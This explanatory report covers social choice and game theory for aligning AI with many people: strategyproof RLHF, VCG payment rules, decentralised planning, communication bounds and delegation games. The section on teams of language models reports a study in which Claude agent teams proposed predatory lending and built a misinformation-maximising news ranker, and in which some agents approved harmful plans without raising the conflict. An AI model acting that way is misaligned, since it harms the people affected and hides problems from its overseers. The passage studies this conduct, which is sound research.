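In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the median to RLHF. In their model, each of N labelers compares pairs of answers, and her reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features. A strategic labeler can respond to the comparisons as though she had different weights. The robot tries to maximise the average reward.

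They first show that labelers can manipulate a method that estimates each labeler's reward and maximises the average. Suppose answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. If both are honest, a wins with a total reward of 1 to b's 3/4. If labeler 1 pretends that her weights are (1, −1), the second feature cancels out and b wins by 3/4 to 1/2. She then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and labeler 2 gets nothing. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the minimum reward.

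The damage can be much greater. A labeler can pretend to care strongly about a feature that nobody values if it comes with something she wants slightly. In a three-feature version of the example, the other labelers together get 0.99 from answer a, and she gets 0.1 from answer b. Answer b also has 0.995 of the feature nobody values. If she claims to care only about that feature, b wins by 0.995 to 0.99, and total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

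Full protection against strategic labeling can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with N labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/N of the best average reward. If the best average is close to 1, the loss can be as large as (N − 1)/N. They prove this by turning voting problems into RLHF problems and applying Gibbard's theorems. For example, ten labelers might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, while all of them value the same second choice at 0.99. Choosing that answer would give an average reward of 0.99, but following a random labeler yields about 0.1. Voting on a fixed pair of answers does no better if the common choice isn't in the pair.

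The printed proof considers only random dictators and fixed pairs. Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that sometimes take a person's second choice, as the turn-taking algorithm does, and these would do better in this example. But with enough answers, every such rule has some rank that it rarely uses, and changing the example so that everyone places the common answer at that rank brings the average back down to about 1/N. This is consistent with the guarantee for the turn-taking algorithm, which gets weaker as the number of options grows.

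To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the average features a policy can produce fill a box, so the robot can set each feature anywhere between its limits whatever it does with the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. It finds the weights that make each labeler's answers most likely (her maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
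2. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights she is answering by.
3. It takes the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights in those regions.
4. It picks the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

With unlimited data, the regions shrink to points and the method is exactly strategyproof. The best policy in a box sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so the robot needs only the sign of each median. This is a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Someone who wants more humour can report a positive weight, but making that weight larger has no further effect.

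With limited data, an estimation error can change a sign, which may give a labeler a small reason to lie. The bound on her gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/q), where q is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover every policy the robot might adopt. Ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could push the robot towards any other policy.

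With N labelers who each make q comparisons, the bound on lost welfare is proportional to √(d/N) + N√(d/q), ignoring logarithms and coverage. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

The first term also relies on the assumption that the median of people's weights is close to their mean. This is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose a third of labelers give humour a weight of 5 and the rest give it −1. The mean is 1, so adding humour raises average reward, but the median is −1, so the robot removes it. Recruiting more labelers doesn't help, because a majority with mild preferences still outvotes a small group that cares a lot, as it did with Pell Grants.

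The box assumption is also restrictive for language models. An answer can't be both as short and as complete as possible, so a policy that gives more of one feature often has to give less of another.

### Voting on one question at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. Each question has two possible answers, and they measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for her, on average, than coin tosses. They prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. This is possible because Gibbard's theorem does not rule out honest voting between two options, and because a person's welfare here is the sum of what she gets from each question. The proof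 would not apply if questions had three answers, or if someone's preference on one question depended on the answer to another.

One such rule picks a person at random for each question and gives her preferred answer. A single model that varies its answers can give everybody the same expected welfare, so the company doesn't need a separate model for each person.

Ordinary RLHF also becomes strategyproof in this model if labelers never make mistakes. The trained model then gives each person the welfare she would get if a random labeler answered each question, so a labeler can't gain by voting for the answer she likes less. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate how much each person cares and then maximise a combined reward, whereas here each response counts as one vote. The result requires the training questions to match those the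 model gets in use, and it fails for a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. If people do make mistakes, someone with a slight preference could gain by answering as though she were certain.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide has unbounded distortion, because a majority with a weak preference can overrule a minority with a very strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In all four datasets, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strong they were. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them were worse off than they would have been with random answers, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and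 under a policy that maximised total welfare.

These results are more encouraging than the worst cases, but the researchers estimated people's preferences from existing choices. Nobody in these datasets had a reason to mislead this mechanism, so the results are evidence of how much is lost by using a rule that rewards honesty, not of whether people would be honest.

### Charging people for their influence

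Payments let the robot consider how much people care without giving them a reason to exaggerate. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The robot asks each person how much money each option is worth to them and chooses the option with the highest total. It then charges each person the amount by which their presence reduced the total value to everyone else.

Suppose a shared robot can do one of three jobs on Saturday, worth these amounts in dollars:

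| Job | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

If everyone is honest, the robot does B. Without Alice, it would still do B, so she pays nothing. Without Bob, it would do A, which is worth 50 to Alice and Carol together. They get 20 from B, so Bob pays 30. Without Carol, it would also do A, which is worth 50 to Alice and Bob together. They get 40 from B, so Carol pays 10. After paying, Bob and Carol are each 10 better off.

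Alice could get A by claiming it was worth 70 to her, but she would have to pay the 60 that the others lost, for a job worth 50. Carol could get C by claiming 50 for it, but she would pay 30 for a job worth 30 and gain nothing, instead of the 10 she gains by being honest. Bob can't lower his bill by understating how much he values B, since the bill depends only on what the others report, and if he understates it too much, he loses B.

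The same reasoning works for any values. A person ends up with her own value for the chosen option, plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus an amount she can't affect. So she wants the robot to maximise the sum of her true value and the others' reported values, which is what it does if she tells the truth.

The $40 that Bob and Carol pay has to leave the group, because sharing it would give Alice a reason to lie. If the robot split it equally, she would get $13.33. She could raise that to $19.33 by claiming that A was worth 59 to her, which would raise the other two bills to $39 and $19 without changing which job the robot does. VCG also fails if people conspire. If Bob and Carol each claim that B is worth 100, neither claim alone changes the outcome, so both pay nothing.

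### Payment rules for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to training a single language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the model to maximize total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group that gives every possible answer some positive reward always gains by understating its reward for the answer it likes least.

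The payment rule charges each group for the loss it causes the others, taking the penalty into account. Reporting its size and preferences honestly is then a dominant strategy for each group, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing. If the provider's reward models have errors of at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. For certain common penalties, when groups report their rewards, any other payment rule that keeps them honest differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on a group's own report. The method doesn't work for the minimum or the Nash product, because these objectives can't be split into a separate term for each group.

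To calculate each group's bill, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without that group, which means N extra training runs for N groups. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider owing money to a group.

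The rule was tested on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the improvement was worth to it, so honesty was the best of the strategies tested. The provider chose from a small set of blended models, and the groups could lie only in these two ways.

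When someone must choose every reply separately, even finding the best option may be too hard. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) considers advertisers who bid to influence a chatbot's answers. VCG requires the exact optimum, which is intractable to find when choosing among language models and difficult to find even for a single reply. The paper instead proposes MOSAIC, which generates a set of candidate replies and draws one according to the advertisers' combined rewards.

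People may also find it hard to put a price on an outcome. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask them to compare outcomes instead. Their example is a grid operator that pays households to reschedule their heating or laundry. A household may not know what an hour's delay costs it but can say which of two schedules it prefers. The operator estimates each household's costs from q such comparisons and uses the estimates to calculate VCG payments. A household's possible gain from lying, an honest household's possible loss and the wasted cost per household all shrink in proportion to 1/√q, ignoring logarithms, so asking four times as many questions halves them. This assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the operator knows how often people make mistakes.

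People who supply ordinary RLHF data are paid for it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) presents a mechanism for workers who may misreport over many rounds to increase either their pay or their long-term influence. Accounting for influence matters because a fixed fee for each comparison doesn't discourage a worker who wants to change the model.

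### The objection from unequal wealth

A rich person may offer more money than a poor person for something she cares about less. In their discussion of costly voting, Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when voters have unequal wealth. In the Saturday example, suppose Carol is poor and each dollar matters five times as much to her. She would then pay only a fifth as much, so her dollar values for the jobs are 0, 4 and 6. Job A now totals 50 and job B only 44, so the robot works for Alice. Everyone is honest and nobody's needs have changed, but the robot no longer does the job that is best for the group.

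Payments suit some principals better than others. Advertisers already express what they want in money, and a hospital department can compare its bill with its budget, although a rich department still has more influence than a poor one. Payments are a worse fit for users of a free chatbot, who don't pay to use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median instead because payments are often impractical.

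Paying people instead of charging them means nobody is too poor to take part, but wealth still affects the outcome. A poor household may accept a cold evening for less money than a rich one, so an operator that minimises total cost in dollars will tend to turn down the heating in poor homes first. Giving everyone equal credits avoids this, but credits keep people honest only if they are worth saving for something else, because someone whose credits expire after the decision has no reason not to spend them all.

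The designer could also correct for wealth directly. If the robot multiplies Carol's bids by five and divides her bill by five, it goes back to choosing B, Carol pays $2, and honesty remains everyone's best strategy. But the designer has to know that five is the right number. Carol can't be trusted to supply it, since a higher number would give her more influence at a lower price, and the designer can't tell from her choices alone how much a dollar matters to her compared with how much it matters to Alice.

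## Several robots with the same objective

Suppose the humans have agreed on one objective W, such as the sum of their rewards, and M robots all pursue it. Nobody then has a reason to mislead anyone. The robots can still interfere with each other, because the best action for one may depend on what the others know and do.

### When several robots amount to one

If all the robots see the same things, they can act as a single robot with more actions. Two robots with five actions each are equivalent to one robot with 25, and ten such robots are equivalent to one with about 9.8 million actions. Each robot can work out the best plan for the whole group and carry out its own part, as long as they all use the same method and break ties the same way. So the game still reduces to a problem for one planner, as it did with one robot.

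The number of humans affects planning more than the number of robots does. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) count the possible rules that assign one human an action for each reward parameter. With 4 actions and 8 possible parameters, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such rules.

Their paper doesn't consider several humans, but the planner's choices can be counted the same way if each human knows only her own parameter and they all want to maximise W. Three humans have 4²⁴ possible combinations of rules, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Each extra human multiplies the number of choices by 65,536, while an extra robot with four actions multiplies it by only 4.

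Malik and colleagues found a way to plan for one human without searching through her rules. The planner considers one robot plan at a time, and each plan specifies how the robot will respond to anything she does. Because she knows everything that is hidden from the robot, the planner can calculate her best action for each parameter separately. This takes 8 × 4 = 32 calculations and leaves only the robot's actions to search. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, and in their tests this change made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

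This shortcut also works for several robots that see the same things, but it seems to fail when there are several humans who don't know each other's rewards. (This argument is not in the paper.) Alice's best action depends on what Bob will do, which depends on a parameter she doesn't know. The planner therefore can't find her best action for each of her possible parameters without considering Bob's whole rule and how likely each of his possible parameters is. Bob's best rule depends on Alice's in the same way.

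The planner could instead improve one person's rule at a time while holding the others fixed. With three humans, each round takes only 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 calculations, although each is an average over the 64 combinations of the other two people's parameters. But the process may stop at a set of rules that changing any one person's rule can't improve, even though changing two at once would help, like the friends who keep meeting at the worse café. The original shortcut works again if the humans tell each other their rewards first, because they can then act as one fully informed human with 64 joint actions.

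### Robots that see different things

Robots often learn about people separately. Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. One robot prepares the drink and another sets out what goes with it. The result is worth 10 if both robots prepare for the drink she wants, 0 if both prepare for the other one, and −10 if they prepare for different drinks. Each robot has a private clue about what she wants that is right 80% of the time, and the clues are independent given which drink she wants.

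If each robot follows its own clue, both are right 64% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time, so the average result is 6.4 − 3.2 = 3.2. If they ignore their clues and always prepare for coffee, the average is 5, which is the best they can do without communicating. If the first robot tells the second its clue and both follow it, the average rises to 8. A robot acting alone never loses by having more information about its user, since it can ignore the information. These two robots have useful information, but they do better to ignore it unless they can share it.

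In general, robots that share a goal but see different things face a Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues ask whether a group of robots has a joint policy with at least a given expected reward, when the number of steps is less than the number of states. They show that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more robots. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

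The corresponding problem for a single robot is PSPACE-complete if part of the state is hidden and P-complete if the robot sees the whole state. Most researchers expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete problems provably have none. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most researchers also believe, NEXP-complete problems take more than exponential time in the worst case.

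The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two robots. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a square grid, when only some types may lie next to each other and one particular type must go in the corner. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give a short version of the proof in a conference paper with the same title. The environment picks two grid positions at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows one position to each robot. Each robot then names a tile for its position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the corner.

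The robots can be certain of losing nothing only if they both follow a single tiling that works everywhere. For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, choosing the positions takes 40 steps, but a robot's policy must name a tile for each of about a million cells. The puzzle is hard for the robots only because each sees just its own position. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need to find two tiles that pass the check for that pair.

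The longer paper shows that the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the robots' observations, taken together, always reveal the full state. Better sensors therefore don't remove the difficulty unless the robots also share what they see. If they could share everything at every step without using time or other resources, they would again amount to one robot. But communication can use a lot of resources. Two robots pushing a box together, for example, may lose time they could have spent pushing. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share what they know only once every few steps. The number of states it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with the interval between exchanges.

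These results concern the worst case, and many teams of robots face easier problems. But they suggest that the faster method for one human has no efficient exact version for several humans. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1982 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that even a simple decentralised decision problem is NP-complete with two decision makers. Several humans who each know only their own reward face a similar problem, though it may be easier when W is the sum of their rewards.

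### What a gesture means

Robots can see the same gesture and interpret it differently. Suppose a cook has two kitchen robots that must both work on the same dish. She wants soup on 80% of evenings and a sandwich on the rest. The right meal is worth 10 to her, and her only signal is to tap the counter, an effort that subtracts 1 from that value. Each robot takes a tap to mean one dish and no tap to mean the other. The cook and both robots share the same payoff, and the table shows its average per evening.

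| | Robot 2: tap means soup | Robot 2: tap means sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: tap means soup** | 9.2 | 0 |
| **Robot 1: tap means sandwich** | 0 | 9.8 |

If both robots take a tap to mean a sandwich, the cook taps on only 20% of evenings, so the average is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. If both take it to mean soup, she taps on 80% of evenings and the average is 9.2. She can get her meal under either convention, but if the robots disagree, they start different dishes whether she taps or not.

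A single planner for both robots would choose the convention worth 9.8. But robots from two companies may have learned their conventions separately, and if each is equally likely to have learned either convention, the average value falls to 4.75. Knowing exactly what the cook likes to eat wouldn't help, because the robots could still interpret her tap differently.

Experience doesn't always fix the problem. If both robots respond to a failed dinner by switching to the other convention, they will disagree again every evening. If each instead switches with probability 1/2 after a failure, they will agree after two failed dinners on average. Half the time they will settle on the worse convention, and then neither robot can improve matters by switching alone. If they followed a rule that the older robot keeps its convention and the other switches, they would agree after only one failed dinner,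 but both would need to have the rule beforehand. The cook could also signal to each robot separately, but this would take more signals.

Real assistance games create this kind of ambiguity because the human's actions are also her signals. The games that Malik and colleagues solved produced the same kind of teaching as the office-supplies game, and that teaching helps only if the robot expects it. In the block game by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, an ordinary IRL robot and one that does an extra round of reasoning respond differently to a block at the side. If they worked together, they could build different shapes even if they started with the same goal and evidence.

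### How much communication agreement takes

In the drinks example, one bit was enough to coordinate two robots. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), revised as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies how much communication larger groups need. Nayebi uses N for the number of agents, counting both humans and AI systems, and M for the number of objectives. In this report, N is the number of humans and M is the number of robots, so the number of agents is n = N + M, and J is the number of objectives.

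Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different information and possibly different prior beliefs, exchange messages and update by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective, the values that any two of them expect differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and beliefs, any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

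J n² log(1/ε).

In the proof, each agent has a private number and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. To bring their estimates within ε of each other, two agents need about log(1/ε) bits, since each bit can halve the remaining uncertainty. Nayebi applies this to each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents and to every objective.

Counting every pair seems to overstate how much communication this example needs. The other agents could send their numbers to one agent, which would add them to its own and send back the total. This takes 2(n − 1) messages of about log(n/ε) bits each. With 100 agents, that is 198 messages, compared with 4,950 pairs. Some other objective might require communication to grow as n², but a sum doesn't appear to. The growth with the number of objectives doesn't depend on this step.

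Even as stated, the bound is small for small groups. With three humans, three robots, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 2,400 bits if we ignore constants, which is about 300 characters of text. The paper also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, but its guarantee is far weaker. The number of messages is at most of the order of

J n² D + J³ n⁷/(ε²δ²).

With δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 10¹⁵ for the same group. The true requirement could lie anywhere in this wide range.

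Nayebi obtains a stronger lower bound, J n² (Dν + log(1/ε)), for a narrower class of methods. In these methods, the agents first construct a common prior, and each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. Here D is the number of states, and ν measures how far apart the agents' prior beliefs are. D can be enormous, since 30 yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where errors would do the most harm.

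The work required can be even greater when agents have limited computing power and estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. For two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances, the paper's formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so a much faster one may exist. There is also a separate lower bound, because agents whose beliefs differ only about very rare events need a very large number of random samples to notice the difference. An agent could avoid much of this sampling by looking for dangerous cases directly, roughly as Nayebi recommends.

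The model leaves out strategic behaviour, which Nayebi expects would make agreement harder. It also measures only whether the agents agree, not whether they are right. Agents who all make the same mistake about what a human wants can agree without sending any messages. Robots also don't always need to agree on the value of every objective to act well together, since they may rank the available actions the same way even if their estimates differ.

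Agreement in this sense also doesn't settle a conflict between people. If each human's reward is one objective, everyone can agree on how much Alice and Bob would each gain from a plan but disagree on whether to carry it out, so the humans still have to choose W.

### Teams of language models

In the examples so far, every robot has considered the whole objective while doing its own part of the work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of language models may not do this. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Their main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, which the company trains to follow a published constitution.

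Ten of the 12 tasks asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The researchers based each scenario on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, so there was a profitable but harmful way to meet the client's request. A language model graded the proposals for business value and compliance with eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

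The other two tasks asked a software team for a working program. A project manager split up the job, and coding agents wrote the parts and approved each other's work. One program recommended news articles to maximize views, and false stories in the collection tended to attract more of them. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran these programs on new data and measured the views, misinformation, costs and missed cases directly.

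With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. A blog post by Shen, Zhu and colleagues gives the example of a bank that wants to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans that would refinance automatically, and minimising regulatory scrutiny. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

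Refusals explain only part of the difference. On the original ethics scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams in the consultancy tasks, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical. Their average scores for 74 proposals were 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the automatic grader. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations for the human raters and 1.74 for the automatic grader.

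The difference also depended heavily on the model. This table gives the team's score minus the single agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

Opus 4.5, the newer model, nearly eliminated the ethics gap in two of the settings. In the news task, its single agents and teams were more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the email format, so its teams were less effective than single agents. A safety test of one agent therefore isn't enough to predict how a team will behave,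 but the results don't show that teams are generally worse. Shen and colleagues claim only that teams are worse in some realistic scenarios. They also chose tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work.

Their reading of the transcripts suggests two causes. The first is the way teams divided the work. An agent asked only for financial projections often didn't consider whether the plan was harmful, and a concern that the manager left out of a subtask tended to disappear. The second is that, in the news task, teams almost always used a language model without explicit safeguards, whereas 30 of the 50 single-agent programs combined one with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters.

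In a Dec-POMDP, each robot sees only part of the situation but maximises the whole team's reward. An agent whose instructions mention only costs may in practice have a different objective, even if it runs on the same model as the others. So training every agent the same way doesn't guarantee that the team shares one objective once it has divided up the work.

The second cause was that agents with concerns often failed to influence the rest. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent wrote a balanced ranking algorithm, then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and didn't point out the conflict. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 sampled organisations, and adding reviews alone didn't close the gap.

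How a team of agents handles objections can greatly change how often it turns down a job. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a job half the time, independently of the others. If the rest carry on without anyone who refuses, the team turns the job down only when all five refuse, which is about 3% of the time. If any agent can stop the job, the team turns it down about 97% of the time. With a majority vote, the rate is 50%, the same as for one agent. Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to be independent, which would bring the 3% and the 97% closer to 50%.

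## Robots that each serve a different human

Robots often work for different people. Two people's assistants may have to agree on a meeting time, and cars with different passengers share the same roads. Even if each robot serves its own human faithfully, the robots can get in each other's way. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with N humans and N robots, one for each human. This is a delegation game because the humans leave every action to the robots. Robot i acts to increase its own payoff uᵢ, while human i gets a reward Rᵢ, which may differ from uᵢ. Both depend on what all the robots do. Welfare W is the humans' average reward, and welfare regret is the highest possible W minus the W they get.

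### Two cars and two routes

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, a motorway, and route B, along the beachfront. A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. If both take A, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3, and if both take B, by 2. The table gives the first car's payoff, then the second's.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
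| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better taking route A whatever the other does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes B. So both take A and the average is 3, although taking different routes would give an average of 4. If these payoffs are also the passengers' rewards, perfect obedience doesn't help, because each car is already doing the best it can for its own passenger.

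The cars could toss a coin for the motorway, which would give each passenger 4 on average. But the car that lost the toss could still get its passenger 3 instead of 2 by taking the motorway anyway, so the cars would need a way to commit to the result.

In the paper, the passengers want something different from the cars. The first passenger prefers the beachfront, and their rewards are as follows.

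| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The cars still both take A, which gives these passengers an average of 2.5 instead of the possible 5. Obedience would help here, because B is never worse than A for the first passenger and A is never worse than B for the second. Cars that chose those routes would reach the best outcome. Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when a robot fails to act in its human's interests, and a cooperation problem when the robots fail to work well together.

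### Four measures

A robot may fail its human because it has different goals or because it isn't competent, and a group of robots may fail to cooperate for the same two reasons. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define four measures, each between 0 and 1.

**Individual alignment** is how closely a robot's preferences match its human's. Since the same preferences can be expressed in different units, the payoffs have to be put on a common scale first. This takes two steps, subtracting a central value, such as the mean over all outcomes, and dividing by the size of what remains, such as its Euclidean length. If ūᵢ and R̄ᵢ are the scaled payoffs of robot i and human i, and ‖·‖ is the same measure of size, then

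IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖ūᵢ − R̄ᵢ‖.

This score is 1 if the robot's and human's preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite. When calculated using the mean and Euclidean length, it depends only on the correlation ρ between the two sets of payoffs and equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2). A robot whose payoffs are uncorrelated with its human's therefore scores about 0.29, not 0.5.

For the two cars, the paper uses a simpler scale, on which every player's payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the distance is the largest gap at any outcome. The first car's largest gap is 4/3, at its passenger's favourite outcome, which is worth 1 to her and −1/3 to the car. Its alignment is therefore 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6. This scale can give an alignment of 0 to preferences that aren't exactly opposite, so the general definition rules it out.

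**Individual capability** is how well a robot pursues its own payoff, given what the other robots do:

ICᵢ = (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available).

If the other car takes A, a car gets 3 for taking A too and 2 otherwise. A car that picks A nine times out of ten averages 2.9, so its capability, ICᵢ, is 0.9. The shortfall is εᵢ = 1 − ICᵢ.

**Collective alignment** is how similar the robots' preferences are to each other. Let mᵢ be the size of robot i's payoffs before scaling, so that a robot with more at stake has a larger mᵢ, and let μ be the average of the scaled payoffs, weighted by mᵢ. Then

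CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖ūᵢ − μ‖.

It is 1 only if all the robots have the same preferences, and 0 if two robots are playing a game in which one's gain is always the other's loss. For the two cars it is 1/3.

**Collective capability** is how much of the available gain from cooperation the robots secure. Let w be their average payoff, w* its highest possible value, and w₀ its value in the worst Nash equilibrium. Let w_ε be its lowest value when every robot falls short of its best reply by up to εᵢ. Collective capability, CC, is the largest δ for which the robots always get at least

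w_ε + δ(w* − w₀).

For two cars that make no individual mistakes, w_ε and w₀ are both 3 and w* is 4, so a guaranteed average of 3.5 gives a CC of 0.5. The CC is the same whether the cars reach that average through promises, conversation, social norms or traffic laws.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can have any value between 0 and 1, depending on the game. A car company could therefore test each car alone, find it perfectly aligned and capable, and still know nothing about how well its cars would work together.

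### How badly good robots can do

The two cars lose only a quarter of the available welfare. In other games, the loss can be almost total even when several of the measures are perfect or close to it.

Lemma 2 of the paper is about perfect control. Suppose Alice's robot and Bob's robot can each help the other's household or refuse. If both help, each human gets 99, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one helps, its own human gets 0 and the other gets 100. Whatever the other robot does, refusing gets a robot's own human 1 more than helping would, so two loyal robots both refuse. Alice and Bob then get 1 each when they could have had 99, a loss of 98% of the range from 0 to 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and shrinking the gain from refusing brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

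Alice and Bob have conflicting interests in that game, since each does best when only the other's robot helps. Lemma 4 shows that nearly identical interests aren't enough either. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma. In the version with K = 99 options, two robots each claim a whole number of dollars from $1 to $99 for their humans. If the claims match, each human gets that amount. If they differ, the human whose robot claimed less gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other human gets the lower claim minus $1.

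If both robots claim $99, each human gets $99. But a robot that expects the other to claim $99 does better to claim $98, which earns its human $100. The other robot then does better to claim $97, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $1. The two humans' payments never differ by more than $3, and collective alignment, computed with the mean and Euclidean length, is about 0.94. As K grows, both collective alignment and the share of welfare that the robots lose approach 1.

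Slightly worse robots might do much better in this game. If two robots both claim $99, each gets $99 for its human, when the most it could have got against the other's claim is $100 and the least is $3. Each robot's individual capability is therefore about 0.99, and together the two can get almost all the money available.

Small mistakes can also be disastrous, according to Lemma 5. In this version, each robot has three options, and the table shows what one robot's human gets.

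| | Other robot chooses A | Other robot chooses B | Other robot chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is best whatever the other robot does, so two perfectly capable robots both choose A and each human gets 100. If both choose B, each robot gets 95% of what it could have got given the other's choice, so each has an individual capability of 0.95, but their humans get less than 1% of what was available. A robot acting alone with a capability of 0.95 would lose at most 5% of its range. With two robots, each mistake also reduces what the other robot can achieve, and individual capability doesn't include that loss.

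Many games are less fragile. If every approximate equilibrium lies close to a true one, small mistakes cause only small losses. Sourbut and colleagues give a bound for that case too.

### What the humans can lose

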